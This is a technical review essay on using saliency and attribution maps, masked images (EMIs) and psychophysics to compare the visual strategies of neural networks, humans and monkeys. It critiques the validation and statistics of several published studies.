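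Sharpness could be more useful for comparing networks. For a single attribution method, a researcher could measure how often the explained model's map of a photograph is closer to the comparison network's map of the same photograph than to that network's maps of other photographs. All the distances would then come from one method, so its scale and sparsity would matter much less. Unrelated maps would score about 0.5, which gives a baseline. However, maps that only trace the outlines in each photograph would score highly for any two networks.

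### Maps that barely depend on the network

Some attribution methods do produce maps of that kind. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random values, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and computed new maps at each stage. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. Gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized, and looked much like the output of an edge detector.

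For integrated gradients and input × gradient, the rank correlation between the old and new maps of photographs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports a similar drop for integrated gradients. But when Adebayo and colleagues took absolute values first, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers.

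The reason is that both methods multiply by the input. Here are four pixels and two networks with unrelated gradients:

| Pixel value | Gradient, network 1 | Gradient, network 2 | Input × gradient, network 1 | Input × gradient, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The signs disagree wherever the product is not zero, but the absolute values put the pixels in the same order, from brightest to darkest. EMIs use absolute values, so both networks would yield the same mask at any budget. (Muzellec and colleagues subtract the average colour from their images before the networks see them, so in their case pixels near that average would score lowest, not black ones.)

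Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Such a network can't share a strategy with one that learned the real labels, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images' content. Yet the maps from integrated gradients and input × gradient still showed the structure of the input clearly, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The maps from gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially.

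*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why guided backpropagation behaves this way. It proves that in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the method's map is approximately the input image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

Suppose a patch of the image has the values $(1, 0)$, and the network has four filters: $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Only the first two respond positively to the patch, so only they pass their ReLUs. Their average is $(1, 0)$, which is the patch. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals from the layers above, so with many filters it adds up the active ones with positive weights and recovers the patch. The ordinary gradient also keeps the negative signals, so filters with positive and negative weights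 largely cancel and leave random noise.

Deconvolution also gives noise in this simple network, but with max-pooling it behaves like guided backpropagation and recovers an imperfect copy of the image. This is because a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small region, which tends to select filters that respond positively to the patch. Nie and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a trained VGG-16. When they made maps for different classes from a photograph of a cat, the saliency maps changed greatly, while the maps from deconvolution and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same.

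Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the problem in more methods that alter the backward pass, including layer-wise relevance propagation. Several of these repeatedly multiply the signal by matrices with no negative entries, which makes different signals converge. For example, if the matrix has rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, four multiplications turn the signals $(1, 0)$ for "cat" and $(0, 1)$ for "dog" into $(41, 40)$ and $(40, 41)$, which point in almost the same direction. In one photograph showing both animals, the maps for the cat and the dog were practically identical.

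Two networks' maps can therefore match because both reproduce the photograph. This can also raise the proxy, since a mask that follows the photograph's edges works for both networks and leaves the same pictures easy or hard for both. Of the six methods with the highest average proxies, five are guided backpropagation or methods that multiply by the input. The sixth, smoothed saliency, ranked first and does neither. This pattern doesn't prove that the photograph explains the five methods' success, but a common influence like this could produce a validation correlation of 0.70 without any shared strategy.

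A researcher could measure this influence by giving the comparison network random weights and computing map similarity again. Any similarity that remains can't come from what the two networks learned. Subtracting it before ranking the methods would give a fairer standard for the proxy.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the sanity checks depends on the task. If a picture contains a single object, a good map for a trained network and a copy of the picture both highlight that object, so the test can't easily distinguish them. The paper instead uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted the object that determined each network's answer and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient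 both passed this version of the test.

This result is compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation partially recovers the image. A trained network's filters may not respond at all to some parts of the image, and those parts drop out of the map. Guided backpropagation may therefore show which object a network responds to, but show little about which features of the object support one class over another.

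### Networks with planted cues

The pictures with two objects suggest a better validation, because the researcher decides in advance which cue each network will use. Suppose that every picture contains a shape and a digit in separate places, and that each class has its own shape and its own digit. The researcher trains several kinds of network:

- Shape networks learn from pictures in which the shape matches the label and the digit is random.
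- Digit networks learn from pictures in which the digit matches the label and the shape is random.
- Flexible networks learn from pictures that are missing one cue or the other, so they have to be able to use both.

On test pictures in which both cues match the label, all three kinds of network can give the right answer. Pictures in which the cues conflict then confirm that the training worked, since a shape network should follow the shape and a digit network should follow the digit. This establishes the networks' strategies without attribution maps, so errors in the maps can't affect the standard.

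The researcher then makes EMIs from one shape network. To create a range of difficulty, the contrast of the shape and the contrast of the digit should vary independently from picture to picture. If the masks keep the shape and hide the digit, the results should look like this:

| Comparison system | Accuracy on the EMIs | Expected proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Another shape network | Depends on the shape's contrast, as for the explained model | High |
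| Flexible network | Depends on the shape's contrast, perhaps less strongly | Fairly high |
| Digit network | Close to guessing | Near zero |

A flexible network resembles a shape network here because it doesn't need the digit. EMIs made from a digit network would distinguish the two, because the flexible network should succeed on them and the shape network should fail.

This design supplies a set of pairs whose similarity is known and varies widely, which the published validation lacks. With five networks of each kind, a researcher would have 105 pairs and could see which values of the proxy separate networks that share a strategy from networks that don't. Because the pairs come from only 15 networks, a confidence interval should be computed by resampling the networks, not the pairs. There is currently no scale for interpreting the proxy's values, though one built this way might not carry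 over to photographs.

Several existing benchmarks supply parts of the design. *XAI-Units* (2025) includes pictures in which the shape to be classified has a known position, and scores a map by the share of its total absolute attribution that falls on the shape or within a 3-pixel border. If this region covers 10 per cent of the picture, a map that gives every pixel the same attribution scores 10 per cent. *XAI-Units* also contains small hand-built networks for logical rules such as AND and OR, which correspond to a system that needs both of two cues and a system that needs either one. The designers set the weights of these networks, so what the networks rely on is known.

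*Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data* (2021) takes a similar approach with artificial images of planted lesions. It computes maps for 200 images not used in training and measures, among other things, how reliably pixels in the lesion score higher than pixels outside it. In both benchmarks the location of the object or lesion is known, but a network trained on the images might use only one edge of it, or something in the background. An accurate map would then get a low score. Checking the network on images with conflicting cues avoids this problem.

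These benchmarks score one network's map at a time, so they can't show whether a behavioural proxy detects a shared strategy. They would be easy to adapt, since the comparison needs only a second network and its answers to the same masked pictures.

Methods that mask pixels can most easily distinguish cues that are in separate places. A bear's outline and the texture of its fur largely overlap in a photograph, so a mask that keeps one usually keeps much of the other. The validation should therefore also test one set of networks that learns to use an object's shape and another that learns to use the texture inside it. If the proxy were as high between the two sets as within them, it could not detect one of the best-documented differences between networks and people.

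## Putting people and monkeys in the place of the second network

When the comparison system is a person, researchers have no second map to check the result against. They can run only the behavioural half of the procedure and must rely on whatever the tests with pairs of networks established. Kohitij Kar's laboratory at York University in Toronto ran such experiments in 2024 and 2025, and changed what it measured between the two.

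### Seventy sets of masked photographs

For the 2024 experiment, Al-Ghetaa applied ten attribution methods to each of seven networks to make 70 EMIs of each of 50 photographs. The masks left 15 per cent of the pixels visible. A hundred online participants each completed about 350 trials of the object discrimination task, or 35,000 in total.

For each of the 70 sets, Al-Ghetaa correlated people's scores with the explained model's scores on the same EMIs. This is the behavioural proxy from the network tests, with people in place of the comparison network. The highest correlation was 0.45, for VGG-16 with smoothed saliency. In their conference paper, Alghetaa and colleagues report the same result but with 300 pooled participants instead of 100. Neither account explains the difference.

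The number of participants matters because each EMI received few answers. With 35,000 trials for 3,500 EMIs, each received about ten, so an accuracy estimate would have a standard error of 0.13 if the true accuracy were 0.80. If 300 people each completed 350 trials, each EMI would receive 30 answers and the standard error would be 0.07. Each participant also saw each photograph about seven times on average, presumably behind different masks. Someone who recognised the bear in one version could remember it when a later version showed almost nothing.

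Al-Ghetaa reports that VGG-16 nearly reached the noise ceiling and concludes that it emulates human recognition well. But this ceiling was the plain correlation between two halves of the human data, which is too low. If people's true accuracies averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.15 across images, and each image had ten answers, the two halves would correlate at about 0.45, while a perfect model could reach 0.79. A network that scored 0.45 would wrongly seem to match people as well as the data allowed.

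The ranking of the networks is uncertain too. With 50 photographs, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.20 to 0.65, and this one was the highest of 70. If all 70 combinations had a true correlation of 0.30, the highest could easily reach 0.45 by chance. Al-Ghetaa suggests that VGG-16 did well because of its many layers, but ResNet-50, which came second, has about three times as many.

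### People and ConvNeXt

Muzellec and colleagues avoided the best-of-70 problem by choosing the network and the attribution method before they tested anyone on EMIs. They chose ConvNeXt, the network whose results on intact photographs were closest to people's, and smoothed saliency, the method with the highest average proxy between networks. They also included deconvolution, which had the lowest average proxy, as a contrast. They then tested 56 people at six pixel budgets on EMIs of 40 photographs that they had not used to make these choices.

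They compared the EMIs with cut-out objects on a grey background and with pictures that kept only the regions a Bubbles experiment picked out. For each kind of picture, they also measured consistency, the correlation between people's image-level accuracies on the altered pictures and on the originals.

| What people saw | Average accuracy | Consistency with the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out objects | 0.93 | 0.38 |
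| Bubbles regions, at the cut-off reported in detail | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| EMIs from ConvNeXt, lowest value at any budget | 0.84 (5% visible) | 0.40 (10% visible) |

People who saw only 5 per cent of the pixels still chose correctly on 84 per cent of trials. With deconvolution, accuracy fell more steeply as fewer pixels were shown. So ConvNeXt's smoothed saliency map finds pixels that people can use, and does so better than a poor map from the same network. Without control masks, though, nobody can tell how much of the 84 per cent depends on the network's explanation.

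Two details of the design are unclear. The paper gives 8,640 trials for the EMIs, which is 40 photographs times six budgets times 36 answers. That covers only one attribution method, and two would need 17,280. Muzellec and colleagues also write that each participant saw each image only once, but 14 people gave at least 36 answers to each cut-out object. Perhaps each person saw an image once with each wrong option. If so, memory could have raised accuracy here as well.

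### Why cut-out objects give high accuracy and low consistency

Removing the background makes some photographs much easier and others slightly harder. Here is an invented example:

| Photograph | Accuracy on the original | Accuracy on the cut-out |
|---|---|---|
| Bear on open snow | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Bear among brown rocks | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Distant plane in the sky | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Dog in a living room | 0.90 | 0.92 |

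Removing the background makes the bear easier to recognise, because the rocks hid it, but makes the plane harder to recognise, because the sky helped people identify it. Average accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.93, but the two columns correlate at −0.25.

Noise and the lack of room near perfect accuracy could also lower the correlation, but they probably explain only a small part of why it is low. Muzellec and colleagues report a reliability above 0.8 in every condition, so correcting the correlation of 0.38 for noise would raise it to 0.48 at most. This suggests a real change in which photographs people found hard.

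Consistency can fall even when an explanation is perfect, so the fall with the cut-outs doesn't show that they fail to capture how people recognise the originals, which is why Muzellec and colleagues call them a "bad explanation". Someone might recognise every animal by its head and never use the background. In the original photograph, this person first has to find the head among the rocks. A mask that showed only the head would explain the person's strategy perfectly, but it would also remove the search and make the hard photograph easy. Consistency would fall for the same reason as with the cut-outs.

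A mask can also score well on this measure by hiding very little. A mask that hid nothing would have a consistency of 1, apart from noise, but would explain nothing. Comparing the consistency of two masks is therefore informative only when they reveal the same amount of the picture. The cut-outs were not matched to the EMIs or the Bubbles regions for the amount revealed.

The difference between 0.56 and 0.38 is also less certain than the reported errors suggest. Muzellec and colleagues give an error of 0.04 for each correlation, but with 40 photographs a correlation of 0.38 has a standard error of about 0.14. Because the two correlations share the same baseline, the right way to test the difference is to resample the photographs and recompute both correlations each time.

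### The quantity changes between steps

In the tests on pairs of networks, both systems saw the same EMIs. The experiments with people and monkeys in 2025 compare different things:

| Experiment | One list of accuracies | The other list |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on pairs of networks | Explained model on EMIs | Comparison network on the same EMIs |
| People, 2024 | Explained model on EMIs | People on the same EMIs |
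| People, 2025, tested on EMIs | People on EMIs | People on the originals |
| People, 2025, no new human trials | Explained model on EMIs | People on the originals |
| Monkeys, 2025 | Explained model on EMIs | Monkeys on the originals |

The validation correlation of 0.70 for ResNet-50 therefore gives limited support to the 2024 experiment, but none to the last three rows. Nobody has tested on pairs of networks whether the quantities in those rows track map similarity. Such a test would take little extra work, because it needs only the networks' results on the original photographs and on the EMIs, which the researchers already have.

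The comparison that needs no new human trials is the main practical attraction of the method, and it is the easiest to satisfy for the wrong reason. Suppose that people recognise bears by the head and a network recognises them by the river. The network's map keeps the river and hides the head:

| Photograph | People, original | Network, EMI | People, EMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
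| Dim | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Dark | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The network's results on the EMIs correlate perfectly with people's results on the originals, because dim light makes both cues harder to see. Yet people can't recognise any of the EMIs. The results correlate because the network already agreed with people on the intact photographs and still works on its own masks.

Muzellec and colleagues leave out the baseline, ConvNeXt's agreement with people on the 40 originals. If ConvNeXt agrees with people about as much before masking as after, the masks add no evidence of a shared strategy.

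They also plot people's and ConvNeXt's results on the same EMIs, each as a correlation with people's results on the originals, and describe the two as parallel. Two lists that each correlate at 0.50 with a third can correlate with each other anywhere from −0.50 to 1. The researchers had the data to compare people directly with ConvNeXt on the same EMIs, which is the measure they had validated, but they don't report that comparison.

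### What the significance tests can support

Each of the main tests has six data points, one for each pixel budget. Muzellec and colleagues compute a result for each of two kinds of picture at every budget, then test whether the six differences between these results average zero.

| Comparison | Reported result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy, EMIs against Bubbles | $p = 0.016$ | Higher accuracy on EMIs at all six budgets |
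| People's consistency, EMIs against Bubbles | $t(5) = 1.746$, $p = 0.07$, one-sided | A hint of an advantage for EMIs |
| Agreement with people on the originals, ConvNeXt on EMIs against people on Bubbles regions | $t(5) = 0.432$, $p = 0.684$ | No detectable difference, which is not equivalence |
| The same agreement, smoothed saliency against deconvolution | $t(5) = 1.888$, $p = 0.009$ | Unclear, because the two numbers don't match |

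The claim that EMIs are more consistent than Bubbles is based on a p-value of 0.07 from a one-sided test, which tests only for an advantage in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.14.

The result of 0.684 supports the abstract's claim that the method achieves "the behavioral validity of Bubble masks" with far fewer trials. But with six points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus five to plus seven times the observed difference. A difference would have to be about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the six values for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. To show equivalence, the researchers would have to decide beforehand what size of difference is negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin.

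For the comparison with deconvolution, a $t$ of 1.888 with five degrees of freedom gives a $p$-value of about 0.06 one-sided or 0.12 two-sided. A one-sided value of 0.009 would need a $t$ of about 3.5. One of the numbers is presumably a misprint, and readers can't tell whether the advantage is statistically significant until the researchers say which.

All six results come from the same 40 photographs, a deeper problem that more budgets would not solve. Testing whether a difference would hold with other photographs and other people requires resampling both.

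### Two monkeys and their inferior temporal cortex

Muzellec and colleagues also compared the networks with two adult male rhesus macaques, which did the object discrimination task on a tablet. A version of ResNet-50 trained without labels, rather than ConvNeXt, was closest to the monkeys on intact photographs. On the same 40 photographs, the monkeys' accuracies correlated with people's at 0.79.

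The network's results on its smoothed saliency EMIs matched the monkeys' results on the originals better than its results on deconvolution EMIs did ($t(5) = 2.79$, $p = 0.019$, one-sided). Muzellec and colleagues write that the better correlation approached 0.79 and infer that people and monkeys share visual strategies. (A figure caption names ConvNeXt as the network, while the text names ResNet-50.)

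In these comparisons, the monkeys' data come only from the original photographs, so the result has the same weakness as the river example and can't show whether a monkey could recognise anything in an EMI. It also adds little evidence about shared strategies. People and monkeys already found the same photographs hard, so almost anything that predicts difficulty for people will also predict it for monkeys.

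The researchers then studied the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the monkey's object-recognition pathway. They implanted arrays of 96 electrodes and averaged the activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared. For every recording site, they fitted a linear regression that predicted its response to a photograph from the activations of a layer of the network. They tested how accurate the predictions remained when the network was given an EMI instead.

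Activations from smoothed saliency EMIs predicted the recordings better than activations from deconvolution EMIs did ($t(5) = 2.91$, $p = 0.017$, one-sided). But the recordings, too, are responses to unaltered photographs. Masking changes only the network's activations, so the test measures how much of the network's normal activity remains after masking. A mask that preserves this activity will preserve its relation to the brain, whichever pixels the brain relies on.

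Muzellec and colleagues describe the method as a causal probe that can reveal whether removing pixels degrades a behavioural or neural system. It could be one if the monkeys saw EMIs while the electrodes recorded. If the cells' responses to a bear persisted under a mask that kept the head but fell sharply under a mask of the same size and texture elsewhere, the experiment would show which pixels those responses depend on.

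### Enough to recognise is not the same as normally used

People's success on EMIs shows that the visible pixels are sufficient for them, but not that they rely on those pixels when they see the whole photograph. Because an EMI shows only fragments, it can make observers switch strategies, as Murray and Gold found with Bubbles.

Psychophysical data can therefore replace an attribution map only in a limited sense. A saliency map shows how a network's score responds to small changes in the complete picture, whereas human accuracy on an EMI measures what a person can do with a small part of it. Human results on negative EMIs would add the missing test of whether that part is necessary.

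### Masks favour the system that chose them

EMIs also start from one system's preferences, and an older dispute shows how misleading this can be. In *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision*, Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped and blurred photographs step by step until people could barely recognise the object. One further small reduction made most people fail. The average drop in recognition, called the recognition gap, was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer models given the same patches. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the models lack.

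Funke and colleagues (2021) re-examined this in *Five Points to Check When Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. They pointed out that people's performance had determined where the cropping stopped. An invented example shows the consequence:

| Width of the patch in pixels | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

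People's recognition drops by 0.70 between 30 and 24 pixels, where the network's drops by 0.05. The network's recognition drops by 0.80 between 50 and 40 pixels, where people's drops by 0.05. A researcher who searches for one system's sharp drop will therefore usually miss the other's.

Funke and colleagues ran the same kind of search, using a network's own responses to choose which patch to keep. The network's recognition gap on the resulting patches was 0.99, so the apparent difference between people and machines had come largely from the way Ullman and colleagues selected the patches. The recognition gap had therefore not been evidence that people and networks use different features, though this result doesn't show that they use the same ones.

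EMIs have the opposite bias, because the network chooses the pixels. The obvious check is to let people choose the pixels and test the network on the resulting pictures. Muzellec and colleagues already have such pictures, made from Bubbles maps, but they report only human results on them. Running ConvNeXt on those 280 pictures would take less than a second.

### Masking in both directions

Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021) did exchange the roles, in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*. They used only 25 photographs but ran 79 experiments with 7,810 participants, and they measured human importance maps with three tasks. People rated how recognisable small patches were in the first task, and judged whether a dot on the picture had moved in the second. In the third, each participant reproduced a dot's position from memory and passed the result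 to the next, so that the dots drifted towards landmarks. Published eye-tracking data from three viewing tasks provided three more maps, for a total of six per photograph.

Correlations between the human maps ranged from 0.14 to 0.86 depending on the tasks, so people, like networks, don't have a single importance map. Langlois and colleagues extracted the component that the six maps had most in common and compared it with maps from several networks. The best match, 0.71, came from AlexNet with a smoothed version of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation and its variants averaged 0.51, compared with 0.27 for methods such as Grad-CAM, which combine the activations of a network's last convolutional layer into a coarse map. The choice of attribution method explained 36 per cent of the variation in the match, and the architecture explained 25 per cent.

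This match doesn't show that AlexNet recognises objects as people do, because it may reflect edges and other structure that draw people's eyes in any task. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produces much the same map after the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Langlois and colleagues also provide some evidence for this reading, reporting that networks predict the human maps about as well as hand-designed saliency models, which contain no information about objects.

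Their masking experiments are more informative. They multiplied a greyscale photograph by a network's map, which dimmed the parts the map marked as unimportant, and showed the result to people for 200 milliseconds. As a control, they used the map of a different photograph. Both conditions used the same set of masks overall, so the masks' texture and the amount they revealed could not explain a difference in performance. People did better with the correct masks for all three attribution methods tested, and best with smoothed guided backpropagation.

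Langlois and colleagues then masked photographs with the human maps and tested the networks on them. They scored each result as $N/(N + r)$, where $N$ is the number of possible labels and $r$ is the rank, for the masked photograph, of the network's original answer. With 1,000 labels, a rank of 1 scores 0.999 and a rank of 500 scores 0.67. All six kinds of human map, and their common component, gave higher scores with the correct mask than with an incorrect one.

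People and networks therefore each benefit from the regions that the other favours. This is better evidence of overlap than the experiments with EMIs, because it includes a control mask and holds in both directions. The conclusion is still modest, because two systems would pass both tests if each favoured the object over the background, even if one relied on the bear's outline and the other on its fur.

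### Maps that people draw

The largest collection of human importance maps comes from ClickMe, an online game in which players teach a network to recognise an object by highlighting the parts of the photograph that identify it. *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Fel and colleagues, 2022) compares these maps with those of 84 networks. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the researchers average all players' maps of an image, compute the rank correlation between this average and the network's map, and divide the result by the agreement between two halves of the players, which is 0.66. A raw correlation of 0.40 therefore becomes 0.61.

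Fel and colleagues found that the most accurate networks had maps less like people's. Their remedy, the neural harmonizer, penalizes a network during training when its gradient map differs from the human one. Harmonized networks had more human-like maps and were also more accurate.

The trade-off appears to conflict with Muzellec and colleagues' finding that more accurate networks behave more like people, with a correlation of 0.90 across 11 networks. The studies used different networks and photographs, but if both findings hold, agreement on intact photographs is a poor guide to agreement between maps. Muzellec and colleagues used agreement on intact photographs to choose ConvNeXt as the best source of a human explanation. A direct test would rank the same 11 networks by each kind of agreement, using the same photographs for both.

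Later work is consistent with the trade-off. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that the closest match to the ClickMe maps came from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a network. Its maps captured about half the variance in the human maps. The paper suggests that, as networks have grown, they have begun to learn visual strategies that biological vision can't easily use.

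Drawn maps record what people consider informative when they have time to think, which may differ from what they use in 100 milliseconds. The network's map also depends on technical choices. The classifier in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) sits on top of a separate network that compresses the image, and the researchers had to adapt the calculation of the map because gradients through that lower network would otherwise have dominated it.

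A match with people also doesn't show whether a map is true to the network. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and tests how useful maps are in practice. Participants studied a network's decisions with or without attribution maps, then predicted its answers on new images without maps. In a task where the network told huskies from wolves by the background, SmoothGrad raised people's success to 1.20 times the level without maps, and Grad-CAM to 1.34 times. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, where half the network's answers were wrong, no method gave a clear benefit.

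### Do the same masks help people and networks?

Müller, Thoß and colleagues asked this question most directly, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*. They blacked out all but 5 per cent of each of 60 photographs. They chose the visible part using people's eye movements, outlines that people had drawn around the important region, or an attribution method (Grad-CAM or XRAI) applied to a ResNet-152. XRAI adds up integrated gradients over segments of the picture. People and the ResNet then judged the same masked pictures.

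In one experiment, 32 people rated how well each visible part showed its category, on a scale up to 10. The network's answer counted as correct if the right label was among its top five out of 365.

| Source of the visible part | Objects: people's rating | Objects: network correct | Landscapes: people's rating | Landscapes: network correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn outlines | 9.7 | 16 of 20 | 7.0 | 3 of 20 |
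| Eye movements | 9.4 | 7 of 20 | 7.2 | 1 of 20 |
| XRAI | 8.6 | 10 of 20 | 5.7 | 0 of 20 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.7 | 6 of 20 | 7.0 | 3 of 20 |

Müller and colleagues conclude that the results with the attribution methods largely agree for people and the network. Both did better with XRAI for objects such as lighthouses and with Grad-CAM for landscapes such as deserts. But for the network, the difference rests on four pictures out of 20 in one case and three in the other. The network got no indoor scenes right with any mask, so no comparison was possible there.

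The disagreement over the human masks is larger. People found drawn outlines and eye movements almost equally helpful for objects, while the network was right more than twice as often with the outlines. The two kinds of mask showed similar content, so Müller and colleagues suspect that some feature of the eye-movement masks made the network less accurate without affecting people. One possible cause is the masks' shape, since eye movements can produce more fragmented regions.

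EMIs made from saliency maps are far more fragmented, so a low correlation between a person and a network may also result from the mask rather than from a difference in strategy.

### The case for controlled experiments

Bowers and colleagues (2022) raise a more general objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. Researchers often rank networks by how well they predict human behaviour or brain activity on a large set of pictures. Bowers and colleagues argue that a network can predict such data well for the wrong reasons, because many features vary together in natural pictures. They call for experiments like those psychologists run, which test a specific hypothesis by varying one factor and holding the others constant. They argue that networks have often failed to behave like people in such experiments.

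The article drew many replies. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Move Forward*, defend shared benchmarks, arguing that vision science needs models that can take any image as input and a common way to evaluate them. Results from controlled experiments can become part of such benchmarks. Golan and colleagues (2023) argue that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of particular networks is a reason to build better ones rather than abandon the approach.

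The replies address the objection that networks are the wrong kind of model, but not the one about what a correlation shows. A better benchmark score wouldn't show whether people and ConvNeXt agree only because the same photographs are hard for both. Masking partly provides the kind of experiment that Bowers and colleagues want, because the researcher changes the picture and observes the effect. But an attribution mask changes several factors at once: which part of the object is visible, how fragmented it is, how much contrast it has and whether its outline reveals the answer.

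A controlled version could use photographs for which two networks' maps give different predictions, such as one where ConvNeXt's map highlights a bear's head and the other network's map highlights its legs. The researcher would draw a smooth region around each part, matching the two in area and roughly in contrast, and make four versions of the photograph: the head alone, the legs alone, everything except the head, and everything except the legs. If people succeed with the head alone and fail only when it is missing, ConvNeXt's map is the better hypothesis. If they succeed with all four versions, either part can replace the other, and the experiment can't show which one they normally use. With 40 photographs and 36 answers to each version, this would take 5,760 trials, fewer than the 8,640 that Muzellec and colleagues report for their EMIs.
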